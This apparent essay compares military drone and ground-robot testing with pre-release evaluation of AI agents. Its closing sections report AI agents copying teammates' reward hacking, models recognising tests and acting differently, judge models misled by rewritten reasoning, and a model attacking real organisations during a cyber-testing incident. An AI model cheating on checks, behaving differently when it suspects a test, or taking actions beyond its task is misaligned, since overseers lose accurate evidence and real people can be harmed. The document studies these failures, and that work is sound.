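In late August 2026, soldiers from the 429th Achilles Unmanned Systems Brigade used AI KIT, Tencore's driving module, on TerMIT robots during a combat mission over a route that took 17 hours. Militarnyi reported the mission on 2 December in *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), which includes Tencore's claim that this was the world's first military operation involving AI-controlled ground vehicles.

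Away from roads, the software looks for a passable route or for tracks left by other vehicles. When the robot meets an obstacle such as a fallen tree, the software assesses the obstacle's size and nature without having to identify it, and a preset rule determines whether the robot continues. A thermal camera detects obstacles at night. Following old tracks is sensible because another vehicle has already crossed the ground, but it may lead robots onto routes that Russian drones are watching.

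All of this information, the photo and the video come from Tencore, and Militarnyi quotes nobody from the brigade. Tencore has also become more confident in its claim to be first. In Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026), published three weeks earlier, Tencore's chief executive said only that its first combat mission was "possibly" the first of its kind. Katola notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (2026) that the company did not name the unit at that time.

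Tencore has not said how often a person took over, which is the most important omission. It also has not said how far the robots drove, what they carried, whether all of them arrived, or how much of the 17 hours they spent standing still. The company says it is still working on letting robots continue without an operator, communications or GPS, and that most missions customers have requested require this. An operator was therefore probably available during the August mission, and the robots probably had a working link or satellite navigation for at least part of it.

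This is hard to reconcile with the November interview, in which the chief executive said that AI KIT's main function was to continue a mission after the robot loses both signal and position, by following pre-programmed instructions. Perhaps the module can handle a gap in contact but not a whole mission without contact, which would still be very useful.

In the best case, the software drove for all 17 hours and nobody intervened. Even then, if interventions happen at random at a constant rate, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is about $3/17$ per hour, or one every 5.7 hours. The single success is therefore compatible with a robot that would need help on about 19 of every 20 trips of this length.

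The company also chose which mission to announce, and with more than 20 modules at the front, there have presumably been other missions. If 20 robots each attempted a route with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64%. Still, the mission makes it likely that the software can drive at least part of a real front-line route, which a demonstration on a test field could not have shown.

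Tencore's other figure is that AI KIT has saved "more than 30% of the assets". The company's chief executive was relaying an audio message from the commander of an unmanned systems regiment, and didn't define the percentage. If a unit used to lose 50 of every 100 robots, saving 30% could mean that it now loses 35, which is 30% fewer, or that it loses 20, because 30 more survive. The commander's satisfaction is encouraging, but the figure can't be compared with others without a definition.

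### DARPA's hunt at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026, six or seven weeks after Tencore's mission, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, staged an exercise in which four experimental off-road vehicles searched for simulated enemies on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes one vehicle climbing a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it spotted a possible target and stopped. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards (270 metres) away.

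The vehicles come from DARPA's RACER program, which develops software for autonomous driving over difficult terrain. Satellite images helped them locate possible targets. An operator supervised all four vehicles and had to approve any attack, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports.

| Front-line difficulty | Tencore, August 2026 | DARPA, October 2026 |
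|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | Probably, but route not public | Yes, rolling hills |
| Hours of continuous operation | 17 hours, including any stops | Duration not reported |
| Enemy drones and mines | A real threat, but no encounters reported | None reported |
| Jamming or lost links | Not reported | None reported |
| Finding an enemy | Not part of the reported task | Yes, but simulated |
| Several vehicles working together | More than one robot, coordination not described | Yes, four |
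| Human takeovers | Not public | Not public |

DARPA's experiment at Fort Knox required more advanced software than TerMITs do. TerMITs have to find a way through, but DARPA's vehicles also had to search for targets and coordinate with one another. Having one operator for four vehicles would be a big improvement on the usual arrangement in Ukraine if the operator rarely had to step in.

But the experiment left out most of what destroys robots in Ukraine. The lead vehicle could safely stop on an open hillside because no enemy was trying to find and attack it. Satellite images show hills well but miss any crater made after they were taken. Because a human must approve an attack, the vehicles also need a working link at that moment, when a real enemy would have good reason to jam it.

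US European Command had asked whether such vehicles could scout ahead of its troops. Jason Gregory, the program's deputy manager, said the aim of the event was to discover their potential value and the "relevant technical challenges". DARPA did not present it as proof that the vehicles were ready for war. A quiet range is a reasonable place to start for that purpose, because engineers can check whether the driving and coordination work before mud, jammers and drones make failures harder to diagnose.

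## Why results on a test range do not carry over to combat

A system's reliability often falls before it reaches combat. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) compares developmental and operational tests of 44 US Army systems from 1995 to 2004. Reliability estimates from the operational tests tend to be considerably lower than those from the developmental tests. The council suggests four reasons: developmental tests use expert operators, leave out the enemy, follow a script that the operators often know, and replace some parts of the system with simulations.

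A poor test result rarely stops a weapons program. The National Research Council cites 52 evaluations that the Pentagon's test office sent to Congress for 2006 to 2011. Half of the systems missed their reliability threshold, and the Pentagon cancelled none of them.

In combat, at least five mechanisms can widen the gap. They usually act together, but each has its own remedy.

### A different mix of conditions

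A system's overall success rate is an average over the conditions it meets:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_c w_c\, s_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of missions in condition $c$, and $s_c$ is the success rate in that condition. Suppose a drone succeeds on 95% of flights in clear air and 30% of flights under jamming. On a range without jammers, it scores 95%. At a front where 70% of flights are jammed, it scores 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.30, or about 50%. A similar change in conditions probably explains part of the HX-2's drop from 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster to 5 in 14 in Ukraine.

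A change in the mix of conditions can also reverse a ranking. A second drone that succeeds 85% of the time in clear air and 80% under jamming would do worse than the first drone on the range, but at this front it would succeed 81.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the first.

Testers can correct for differences between test and combat conditions if they know the mix of conditions that real missions will involve. Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, told the council's workshop that if only 10% of test drives cross rough ground but 80% of real missions will, testers can give the failures on rough ground more weight.

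In one of Ellner's examples, a vehicle with a turret stood still on mains power during a developmental test while the contractor's technicians operated it. The turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate, and reweighting the results to match expected use raised its share to 23.9%. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret's share was 60.4%. Reweighting moved the estimate in the right direction but missed most of the increase, because it can't add failures that the test never provoked.

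### Chained steps and shared causes

A drone strike succeeds only if the drone launches, reaches the area, finds the target, stays on it and detonates. If these five steps are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the strike succeeds with probability $p^5$. That is 77% when $p$ is 95%, but only 33% when $p$ is 80%. A demonstration that starts with the drone in the air and the target in view tests only the last steps. The same is true of the 80% hit rates for terminal guidance if they count only drones that locked on.

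Jamming can disrupt several steps of the same flight, so the steps do not fail independently. Suppose that a strike has five steps, that 40% of flights meet jamming, and that each step works half the time on those flights and always works on the others. Each step then succeeds 80% of the time on average. If failures were independent, 33% of strikes would succeed, but in this example 61% do, because the failures are concentrated in the jammed flights.

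Shared causes therefore make a single chain more reliable than it looks on paper, but they make backups much less useful. In this example, one drone fails 39% of the time. If two drones failed independently, both would fail 15% of the time. If both fly into the same jamming, both fail 38% of the time, so the second drone adds almost nothing. Anduril's boats had a similar weakness and idled together because they ran the same software.

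Missile interceptions in Ukraine are clustered in a few engagements. *Iskander* (2025), by the London defence think tank RUSI, counts 179 ballistic missiles fired in 50 attacks from June to September 2025. Ukraine shot down 67 of them, or 37%. If each missile had an independent 37% chance of interception and the attacks were equally large, Ukraine would have shot down nothing in about 19% of the attacks. It actually shot down nothing in 72% of them, and six engagements accounted for 52 of the interceptions. An obvious cause shared by missiles in the same attack is whether one of Ukraine's six Patriot batteries was protecting the target.

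### An opponent who adapts

Unlike the weather, an enemy adapts to a drone after studying it, so even a rigorous test result can become outdated. This seems to have happened with Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS.

The US Army ran the operational test of its Excalibur shell in Arizona in early 2014, under a plan that the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E) had approved. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* gives a reliability of 97%, against a requirement of 90%, and a median miss of 2 metres across all the shells. The shell met its accuracy requirement with or without GPS jamming.

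The Washington Post reported in 2024 on confidential Ukrainian assessments of the shell. More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but within months fewer than 10% did, which the assessments attributed to Russian jamming. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* reports that researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 shells, and that confirmed hits fell from a high of 55% to 7% in July. Ukraine stopped using the shell, and the United States stopped sending it.

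The exact size of the decline is uncertain, because Ukrainian gunners fired far fewer shells in the later months and nobody saw where many of them landed. But if the true hit rate had stayed at 55% and the assessments had counted every unseen shell as a miss, observers would have had to overlook about seven of every eight hits in July. Poor observation may explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it.

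The most likely explanation is that the 2014 test accurately measured the shell's performance against the jamming the Army used that winter, and that Russia's jamming in 2023 was different. Ukraine may also have received a different version of the shell from the one tested. Jamming defeated Anduril's first Ghost drones in Ukraine too.

Software updates can restore a lost capability, but they also make the last test less relevant. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between military platforms, which governments buy over decades, and their software, which has to change within days or hours. It recommends continuous testing and warns that methods proven in civilian industry still need validation against an adversary.

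### What gets shown and published

Suppose that a system succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, and that the public hears about a share $a$ of the successes and a share $b$ of the failures. The apparent success rate is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If a drone hits 30% of the time, and its maker releases 90% of the hits and 10% of the misses, the hit rate in the public record will be 79%, even if every report is true. Leaks can create the opposite bias. If 10% of the hits and 90% of the misses became public, a drone that hits 90% of the time would appear to hit only 50% of the time.

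The bias disappears when successes and failures are equally likely to be reported ($a = b$), so a small random sample of flights is better evidence than a large selected one. Ukraine's count of completed ground robot missions is an extreme case because it leaves out every failure ($b = 0$).

The National Research Council recommends that testers in official tests report every failure and, if they drop one from the data, document the reason so that others can review it. It also recommends that they examine failures in runs they score as "no test". A manufacturer could follow the same rule by publishing a list of excluded flights alongside its hit rate, even if secrecy prevented it from describing each flight in detail.

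### Crews, maintenance and supply

The share of time that a machine is ready for use depends on how long it takes to repair as well as how often it breaks:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{average time between failures}}{\text{average time between failures} + \text{average repair time}}$$

A robot that runs for 20 hours between failures is available 95% of the time if the maker's engineer stands beside it and fixes each fault in an hour. If a front-line unit waits 20 hours for a part, the robot is available 50% of the time. Operational tests can also miss faults because they are short, and the council notes that they are poorly suited to finding those caused by fatigue, ageing and long exposure to the environment.

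Crews also avoid weapons that are hard to use. Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped firing Excalibur before American deliveries ended, partly because each shell needed time-consuming calculations and programming. Scouts at Fort Irwin left most of their drone batteries behind because of the weight.

William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that when soldiers in a desperate fight receive a new weapon, "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside". Experts told The Washington Post that he was describing a small glide bomb adapted for ground launch. LaPlante blamed the bomb's failure on jamming and on tactical and logistical problems. The air-dropped version did far better.

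A human operator can also make an accurate system less accurate. Helmer and colleagues point out that testers often assume operators will correct a machine's errors, and overlook the chance that operators will reject its correct choices. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, and its operator corrects half of its errors but overrules a tenth of its correct answers. Together they are right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time, compared with 90% for the software alone.

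### Image recognition on unfamiliar views

A change in conditions is especially dangerous when the software gives no sign that anything is wrong. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

The program performed well at first, when it searched for one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. The testers then switched to a sensor that looked almost straight down, and had the program search for several missiles. The program's accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", Simpson said, but its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data. A rule that allowed action only above 80% confidence would probably have let most of the errors through.

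Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test in which the input changed. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. Simpson gave no sample size, but later research supports his general point.

Detectors trained on photographs taken at ground level do much worse on pictures taken from the air. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that two standard detectors lost 30% and 50% of their performance on aerial images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five newer detectors, which search for whatever object a user names, on 3,592 aerial images. The best one found about a quarter of the objects, and 69% of its detections were false. Its combined score for misses and false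 alarms fell from 0.53 on one set of aerial images to 0.12 on another, so a result on one set does not necessarily hold for others.

Tsourveloudis also found that one detector scored about 15 times higher when the prompt listed only the kinds of object in the picture. A trial gives software similar help if the operators know that every vehicle on the range is a target.

These detectors had no special training on aerial images, and a military developer would surely provide some. Such training helps but doesn't solve the problem. *LiG-DETR* (2026) takes a detector designed for small objects in aerial images and tests it in unfamiliar weather and light. The detector's average precision was 5 points higher than an earlier model's, but still only 29.1%. Average precision penalises both misses and false alarms, so it can't be read as a hit rate. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational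 Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that modern detectors also lose accuracy when the geography changes.

The Pentagon's Maven targeting system, which is already in service, correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

### What simulations predict

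Developers can simulate conditions that are too expensive or dangerous to stage, but a system may perform differently in the real world than in simulation. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys its causes and ways to reduce it.

Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested five AI control systems for a cheap robot arm, each on the same 45 arrangements of household objects in simulation and on a real table. None of the systems had been trained on real data from the laboratory's setup. Success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than in reality. The best system scored 84% in simulation and 64% in reality, while the worst scored 24% and 16%.

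However, the simulation ranked all five systems in the right order, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 120. A ranking may therefore carry over even when the percentages don't, which is some reason to trust the Pentagon's drone leaderboards more than the success rates behind them. But Hickok's robot had no opponent, and jamming could change a ranking by hurting some drones much more than others. Hickok also notes that when other researchers retested another simulator, its ranking matched the ranking of real robots only weakly.

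Much of the gap between simulated and real results on Hickok's bin tasks arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the arm knocked it out of place. One system put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. Testers would be unlikely to list the weight of a bin among the main risks, so they can't expect to identify every important difference in advance.

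Simulations can also underestimate real performance. In *X2Real* (2026), simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.84 overall, but one robot put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts and never in simulation. That robot had trained only on real data, whereas Hickok's systems had trained for the task in simulation. Both results fit Simpson's explanation for the Air Force program, since in each case the software did better in the surroundings it had trained in.

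### How many trials a claim needs

If a system's true reliability is $R$, its chance of succeeding $n$ times in a row is $R^n$. To claim a reliability of at least $R$ with confidence $C$ after a perfect run, a tester needs $R^n$ to be no more than $1-C$. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, solve this for the number of trials:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log R}$$

For 90% reliability at 95% confidence, the formula gives 28.4, so the system must succeed 29 times in a row. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials considerably:

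| Reliability claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Twenty-nine successes in 30 trials sounds almost as good as 29 in 29, but Gilliam and colleagues calculate that it supports a claim of 90% reliability with only 81% confidence. The HX-2's 17 hits in a row support a claim of about 84%. (The earlier interval for this result started at 80% because it also left room for error at the upper end.)

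The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability of success stays the same. Trials are not independent when their outcomes share a cause, and the probability of success changes when the enemy adapts or a software update changes how the system behaves.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. NASA uses the 29-trial standard for some inspections for cracks in spacecraft parts. The standard requires at least 29 specimens with flaws of one target size, and the result covers only that size (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*).

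A buyer might want to know how a drone performs by day and night, in clear and wet weather, with and without smoke, against still and moving targets, and with and without jamming. These five pairs of conditions give 32 combinations, and testing each one 29 times would take 928 trials. If every trial destroyed a drone that cost as much as Stark's Virtus, roughly €123,000, the drones would cost about €114 million. Statisticians can reduce the number of trials by assuming, for example, that rain harms performance about as much by day as by night. This saves a lot of money, but some conditions may do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest.

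Single-use weapons add another difficulty, because testing uses up the ones shown to work. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) gives an example with a stock of 100 items. If 37 are tested and all pass, the tester can be 90% confident that no more than five of the original 100 were defective. But if the test destroys those 37, all five defective items could be among the remaining 63, so the reliability the tester can claim falls from 95% for the original stock to about 92% for the items left.

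### Bias and improvement in combat records

Makers can fairly object that combat figures are biased too, and that a low success rate in combat may reflect the circumstances more than the weapon. RUSI warns that a missile getting through doesn't necessarily mean Patriot failed, because many of the targets had no Patriot battery nearby.

A range trial may count every attempt, but it has no real enemy, and better record-keeping cannot fix that. Combat records include the effects of the enemy, mud and tired crews. They often lack a proper count of attempts, but an army can largely fix that by logging every one.

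Some weapons improve with use, so their first months in combat can be a poor guide to later performance. Ukraine's first JDAMs, which are satellite-guided bombs, lost accuracy within weeks of their introduction in February 2023 and missed by between 20 metres and 1.2 km. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a version more resistant to countermeasures in May. Russia strengthened its countermeasures and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, but it was above 60% for much of the year.

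Patriot has improved over a much longer period. RUSI credits the system's poor performance in the 1991 Gulf War with driving some of the later progress in missile defence. Such gains can be lost, though. Ukraine intercepted 20 of 128 ballistic missiles (16%) in the first months of 2025 and 67 of 179 (37%) that summer, but only 14 of 78 Iskanders (18%) in the first 24 days of October.

The small glide bomb that did badly from ground launchers is the best counterexample to the general pattern. According to the Ukrainian assessments, nearly 90% of the bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets despite Russian jamming. But Ukraine first received the bomb in November 2023 and the assessments ended in April 2024, so Russia had at most six months to respond, about as long as Excalibur's hit rate took to collapse.

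## What the cases imply for testing AI agents before release

Developers of AI agents, much like an army that buys a drone after range trials, infer from good test results that the system will also do well in use. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without approval of each step. Its developer runs tests, called pre-deployment evaluations, to predict how it will behave after release. Like trials on a range without jammers, these tests can mislead if they leave out conditions that are common in use.

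### Eight assumptions behind military tests

An assurance case sets out this kind of inference so that others can check it. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. For the HX-2, the claim might be that the drone hits 90% of its targets in combat, and the evidence might be its 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster. The argument would have to explain why Munster resembles the front in Ukraine. Press releases about drones usually give the claim and some of the evidence but leave out the argument.

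*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this argument holds for agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. The US Department of War launched one such program, Agent Network, in June 2026. Its agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

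Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified the assumptions behind each practice. They found eight assumptions in four clusters and argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, and a sample can stand for each class | It works out new actions as it goes |
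| | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| | The connected tools and systems stay the same | It gains tools or helper agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated runs are independent tries of one stable system | A small early variation changes every later step |
| | Evidence holds until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without any update |
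| | The goal stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts that passed their tests behave the same when combined | It acts on whatever another agent writes to it |
| Supervisability | A person can follow what is happening and step in | It acts too fast or too opaquely for its supervisor |

One of their hypothetical examples is an agent that tracks the ships around a naval task group and passes that picture from one watch to the next. Its memory stores its own inferences along with the sensor reports, and the officer taking over can't tell which is which. After some weeks the agent may behave differently from the one that passed the tests, even without the new software or parts that it took to change the HX-2. Its version number stays the same, so no rule requires a new test.

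In another example, an agent proposes reassigning two units. The first change moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second removes the unit that screens the main force, an hour before the main force attacks. A tester who sorts behaviour into classes would class both as reassignments and might check only the harmless one.

Some experimental evidence goes against the composability assumption. Richard and colleagues cite Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), who attacked two AI models separately and got unsafe output from each less than 3% of the time. When they used the two models together, they got it 43% of the time.

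Richard and colleagues conclude that the weakest part of testing is the argument from test results to predictions about use. A test can meet every requirement in the rulebook and still not justify such a prediction. This seems right, but they reached it by reasoning from public documents and a dozen interviews, and they say that no empirical testing has been done. Their paper identifies where the inference could fail but doesn't estimate how often it does.

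### The narrower claims that survive

In their review, they reject broad claims such as "this agent is safe for planning operations" and propose ten narrower ones that testers could support if the methods mature. None of the ten covers human supervision, because testing supervision requires studying the supervisors as well as the software.

A narrower claim is that the agent can be trusted in a stated role under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already make a similar claim when they list the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. A battlefield is much harder to describe in advance, and the enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions that the description doesn't cover.

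To recognise a bad plan when the final answer looks fine, testers have to examine the whole series of steps. This is slow, so they often use a second AI model as the judge, but these judges are easy to mislead. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which rewriting an agent's reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

The most dependable claim about an agent is probably that a separate program checks its high-consequence actions against fixed rules and blocks forbidden ones. Testers can check the blocking program without predicting everything the agent might try. But the rules must be explicit. A program can enforce "do not issue orders to units outside this list" but not "follow the commander's intent."

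Testers could also report how much an agent's behaviour varies between identical runs. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether a change in behaviour is meaningful. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

### Paid work and checkable tasks

For performance, the closest thing agents have to a measure of field reliability is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for each of two other leading models.

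Agents look stronger on tasks that a program can grade. The evaluator METR reported in the same month that public models complete half of its new, harder tasks with checkable answers when those tasks take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Yet even Fable 5.2 did worse than the human professional on nearly 59% of the freelance projects.

The two measures cover different work, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to the marking. But the gap resembles the difference between hits per drone delivered and hits per drone that has locked on. A client wants a finished project, and an agent can fail at any step between reading the brief and handing over the files. Tasks that can be checked have usually had the vague parts of the brief removed.

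A bad result can also go out of date quickly. The index's top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so anyone who used the 2.5% score to plan for 2026 would have badly underestimated agents.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Most evaluations test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads in such teams.

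The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests used to mark the code was faulty and failed correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test, so an honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

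For a team of 16 agents, testers using the solo rate of 7% would expect about one to cheat. If that cheat is accepted and the other 15 agents see it, about 14 of them would also cheat at the 94% rate. Like Anduril's boats, agents built on one model can all fail together, so their chances of cheating are not independent.

However, the jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of having a cheat to copy, because the team instructions also included a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. An experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record provides a fairer comparison. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, and from 17% to 58% for a related model.

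Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing the code, which was nearly always labeled "rejected". Warnings from honest agents helped more. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

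Cheating did not spread in every case. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the model and the task. Developers have to test the team itself, because they can't assume either that it will go wrong or that it will behave like its members.

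### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a drone, an AI agent can often tell whether it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended.

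AI models have only recently become able to detect when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the detection rate at 1 to 2% for an earlier Claude model and 20.6% for experimental models. These rates come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to nearly matching American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

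In the worst case, recognition would make tests nearly worthless. Suppose that an agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, only 40 of 1,000 test runs can reveal anything, and the chance that all 40 look clean is $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%. The testers would probably report no misbehaviour. In a million real tasks with no such suspicion, the agent would misbehave 10,000 times. (The 1% and the perfect behaviour are invented.)

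But the evidence is mixed on whether agents that suspect a test behave differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

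In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, which reversed direction when the stated purpose was wrong.

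The two results may be compatible, because peralice's added line told the agent both that it was in a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. If so, an agent's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than its suspicion that it is being tested. An agent that guesses wrong may fail a task in testing that it would have completed in real use, so a bad score can also be misleading.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The score was high in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without knowing the direction of the effect, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety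 results up or down.

Agents can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the model's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the challenge that affected real people and organisations.

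The model might be excused if it thought those people were part of the simulation. AISI researchers checked whether it did by rebuilding the test as a closed simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because an agent that wrongly treats real people as simulated in a test could do the same after release.

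### What software testers can do that armies cannot

Testing an AI agent costs far less than crashing drones in tests. If an agent completed 3,000 test runs without a failure, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.1% under the conditions tested. No army could afford to run the same test with 3,000 loitering munitions. But agents are also used far more often than drones, and at a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

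Developers can also replay real use, which is impossible with a war. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often each type of misbehaviour would occur after release. Because the conversations are a random sample of real ones, they cover roughly the same mix of conditions as real use, and the new model identifies them as tests about as rarely as it does in real use.

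The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half after release. The usual method, which uses prompts chosen for their difficulty, got 7 right. This is good evidence that tests made before release can predict behaviour in use, but it is limited to chat, and the forecasts of exact rates were no better than assuming no change from the previous model.

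The worst forecast was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system, such as tools that responded differently, rather than to changes in what users asked. Hickok's robot arm had a similar problem with its plastic bin. Agents use tools much more than chat models do, so this problem will probably be worse for them.

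Reliability at a task is also different from safe behaviour. For an army, a drone that misses is simply unreliable, but an AI agent that passes every test by cheating has a serious fault that its perfect score doesn't show. During AISI's hacking challenge, greater skill would only have made the unsanctioned attacks more dangerous. A score of 41.3% on freelance projects also doesn't show what happened in the other 58.7%, because handing in a dull logo and deleting the client's files would both count as falling short.

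A demonstration is much better evidence of a danger than of reliability. If an agent attacks real people even once, that is enough to show it is capable of doing so, whereas a single successful flight shows very little about a drone's hit rate. Showing that a danger is absent takes a great many trials, in conditions where the agent would have the opportunity and the motive to cause harm.

### General-purpose models on drones

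A drone controlled by a general-purpose AI model has the problems of both drones and AI agents. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, finds that such models can't yet match human drone operators. Small models respond quickly but can't handle many of the complex decisions a battlefield requires. Large models can make complex decisions in context, but they are too slow for many drone tasks and have not yet been shown to perform reliably under variable conditions.

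The largest models also need more memory and power than a small drone can carry, so the drone would have to reach a computer elsewhere through a link that an enemy can jam. The Uran-9 failed in Syria largely because of such a link. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest, and notes that a model that fits on a drone won't necessarily be effective in combat.

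A company could test a large model in a data centre and then field a smaller one, much as Helsing may have tested one version of the HX-2 and delivered another. The company would need a separate argument, and preferably separate tests, to show that a claim about the large model also holds for the small one.

GovAI recommends that the Pentagon develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making under harsh real-world conditions, and keep training large numbers of pilots in the meantime. It also expects militaries to field less robust systems anyway, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly forces. Using them this way is a reasonable way to gather evidence, as long as nobody treats success at these easier tasks as proof that a drone can tell a soldier from a civilian.

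### What the remedies would add

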